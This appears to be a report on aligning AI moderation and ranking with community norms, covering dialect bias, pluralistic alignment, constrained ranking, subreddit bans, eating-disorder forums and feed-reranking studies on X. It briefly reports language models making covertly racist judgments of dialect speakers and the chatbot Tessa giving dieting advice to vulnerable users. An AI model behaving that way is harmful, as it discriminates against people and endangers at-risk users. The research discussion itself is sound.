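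Perspective is about to close, and unlike in 2019, a developer can now tell a moderation model that a word is friendly in one community and hostile in another. But the bias may survive in a less visible form. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had reduced the models' openly racist statements without removing this pattern. The models were from 2023 or earlier and the tests were not about toxicity, so they don't show how a late-2026 moderator performs. They are still a reason to test a detector separately on each dialect, even if its explanations sound fair.

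A fair procedure could also help decide which rules should apply to every community. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover which morality is true. He considers building on existing agreement, such as human rights, and combining people's views through voting or discussion. He also considers the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles without knowing their place in society. People who didn't know whether they would be a player, a historian or the suspected cheater would probably ban publishing addresses in every community, but they would have no reason to ban jokes in all of them.

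*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. So a system that drafts answers for r/AskHistorians should cite sources, one that writes banter for r/2007scape needn't, and one that helps moderators should apply the rules consistently, regardless of what members find funny. Stakeholders can include people outside the community, so the suspected cheater would have a say, which a model trained on members' votes can't provide.

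Kazeev and Phan agree that alignment isn't a matter of matching preferences, but they don't trust negotiation to replace a shared minimum standard, because parties with harmful values may agree on harmful rules. That is a real risk when a small group of like-minded people negotiates. Their position leaves open who would write the standard. They suggest publishing it in numbered versions with reasons, so that affected communities can challenge it. This seems compatible with Gabriel's approach, and something like it would be needed to catch errors such as the ones Sap and colleagues found.

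### Maximizing a community's reward within the minimum

A system can combine the two targets by discarding everything that breaks the minimum and then ranking what is left by the community's own score:

$$\text{choose } x \text{ with the highest } s(x, c), \text{ provided that } h_j(x) \le \tau_j \text{ for every limit } j.$$

Here, *s(x, c)* is again the community's own score, *h<sub>j</sub>(x)* is the estimated chance that the comment breaks limit *j*, and *τ<sub>j</sub>* is the highest such chance the platform allows. The limits are the same in every community.

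The table applies this to three replies to the question about plate armour. It sets the sourced paragraph at 0 in both communities. The joke's numbers are the score differences from the start of the report, and the other numbers are invented.

| Reply | Score in r/2007scape | Score in r/AskHistorians | Chance that it breaks the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour joke | 1.4 | −2.9 | 1% |
| Sourced paragraph | 0 | 0 | 1% |
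| Joke that includes a user's home address | 3.0 | −3.5 | 98% |

In both communities, any sensible limit rules out the reply with the address. The system then picks the joke for the players and the paragraph for the historians, without using a prosociality score to choose.

Subtracting a penalty from the community's score would be less reliable than setting a strict limit, because a high enough score could still outweigh the harm to a person. With a penalty of 2 points multiplied by the chance of a violation, the reply with the address gets 3.0 − 1.96 = 1.04 in r/2007scape and loses to the joke, which gets 1.38. But if the players scored the reply with the address 4.0, it would get 2.04 and win.

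Enforcing the limit depends on the detector's accuracy, and serious violations are rare in most communities. Suppose 10 of 10,000 comments publish somebody's private information. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other comments will flag 9 violations and about 100 harmless comments. At this error rate, a moderator should check flagged comments before any are deleted. If the detector is twice as likely to misclassify harmless comments in one dialect, speakers of that dialect will also have their harmless comments flagged at twice the rate.

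### When the community rewards the violation

Filtering comments by a shared minimum standard and then ranking the rest by members' approval works well if members mostly reward comments that meet the standard anyway. It works badly in a community that exists to violate the standard. Suppose half of the 100 comments in a thread are abusive, and a detector catches 90% of those. The filter leaves 50 acceptable comments and 5 abusive ones. If members like abuse best, ranking by their approval puts the 5 comments the detector missed at the top of the page.

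Evidence from Reddit gives a reason to close some communities instead of filtering them. In 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate and a subreddit devoted to racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) compared members of the banned subreddits with similar users of other subreddits. More of the members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the subreddits they moved to saw no significant increase. The study measured hate speech using a list of words typical of the banned communities, so it could have missed people who switched to new words.

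They also couldn't follow people who left Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) did this for two other communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, which moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became smaller and less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization on the new site, while the results for r/Incels were less clear. Bans therefore seem to work well for the platform that imposes them and to reduce a community's reach, but it is less certain whether they make the remaining members more dangerous.

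These studies support banning communities organized around abuse, but they are weaker evidence for banning a community with a few bad threads, where most members would lose a forum because of what a minority posted.

Eating-disorder forums are a harder case because the people at risk are the members themselves, and many of them go there for support. Judges compared replies from Gerard and Volkova's models for such forums on relevance and on authenticity, which meant matching the community's usual tone and way of talking. Neither criterion covered safety, and a reply can sound like a sympathetic member while encouraging the illness, so a higher win rate doesn't show that a reply would be good for the person reading it.

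Gerard and Volkova say that correction has to come from outside the method, through filtering the data or adding safety checks, and that communities with harmful norms still need human supervision. The researchers worked with clinical experts to prepare the data. Clinicians would also need to help write the limits and test the replies for a system that talks to members.

A general standard might not be strict enough. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. Such advice can be unremarkable on a fitness site but dangerous for people with an eating disorder. A general standard can also be too strict. A filter that blocks every mention of weight or food would stop members of an eating disorder forum from describing their recovery.

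The shared rule should therefore be broad ("do not encourage people to harm themselves"), and people who know the illness should decide what breaks it in this setting. Members have some of that knowledge, particularly those who have recovered, but recovered members may no longer be there to vote. If a system can't find a reply that is both safe and useful, it should direct the person to human help instead of answering in a member's voice.

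### Feeds that several communities read

A subreddit's own page has a fairly clear audience, but Reddit's front page mixes posts from many subreddits. The armour joke may reach a historian who follows both communities and a reader who has heard of neither. It would make no sense to apply r/AskHistorians' rule there, because nobody posted the joke in r/AskHistorians. But the players' approval doesn't show that everyone else will want to see it.

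A platform can't compare posts from different subreddits by their local scores, because a 3 from r/2007scape isn't necessarily better than a 2 from r/science. It could compare ranks instead, and treat a post in the top 5% of one subreddit as equal to a post in the top 5% of another. It should also decide separately what may stay up and what to recommend to strangers. Friendly insults between players, for example, may be fine to leave up but a poor choice to recommend.

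A mixed feed has no single community whose norms a platform could follow for the rest of the ranking. Platforms can use a common standard or let each reader choose, and researchers have tested both on X.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a shared standard. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as harmful to democracy. The idea goes back to *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social science measures directly into ranking rules.

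In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension changed nothing for three days. Then, for a week, it moved these posts down for some people and added them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The posts made up about 11% of what people saw at the start. Moving them down cut exposure by 91% compared with the control group, and adding them raised it by 23%.

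| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer such posts | More such posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues compare the day-after changes in warmth with about three years of rising hostility between the parties. But plausible values for the 2.1-point gain run from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. The changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey, and the study doesn't show how long the change in warmth lasted. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version that *Science* published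 in November 2025, reports no detectable difference between the parties.

Reranking had no significant effect on time spent on X, reposts or likes, and about three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience. This is good news for a platform that worries about losing users, but it makes consent more pressing, because a platform could change how millions of people feel about their opponents without their noticing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team was careful not to remove posts because of concerns about censorship.

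The experiment shows that a common standard can reduce a harm that goes beyond any single community. But the rule applied only to political posts and would not have moved the armour joke, so the experiment doesn't show that the same standard should rank everything else.

Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the alternative in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. A language model rated each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 values in the latest version of Schwartz's theory, such as caring and tradition. Each user gave every value a weight from −1 to 1, and a post's score was the sum

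$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_k,$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the user's weight for value *k* and *v<sub>k</sub>* is the post's rating. A post with the top rating for caring would gain 6 points for a user who gave caring a weight of 1, and lose 6 for one who gave it −1.

The researchers first ranked 141 people's feeds by a single value that mattered to each person. When participants saw this feed next to X's usual one, they correctly identified it 76% of the time. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognized their feed 73% of the time if they had changed one weight, but only 62% of the time if they had changed more, compared with 50% for guessing. People may find it hard to tell how a detailed set of preferences changes their feed.

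The rankings chosen by the 47 people who could change all 19 weights were almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 would mean the same order). X's feed gave the most weight to pleasure and novelty. People's own settings raised posts about concern for others much more than posts about status and success. This is some evidence that the posts people react to are not the ones they would choose on reflection, although the study measured whether people recognized their feeds, not whether they were happier with them after a month.

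Personal settings work for the historian who also plays RuneScape, because that reader can ask for more jokes or fewer. They don't solve the problem of the posted address, because a reader who would enjoy seeing it has no more right to it than the players who upvoted it. The shared minimum standard therefore has to apply before anyone's weights do.
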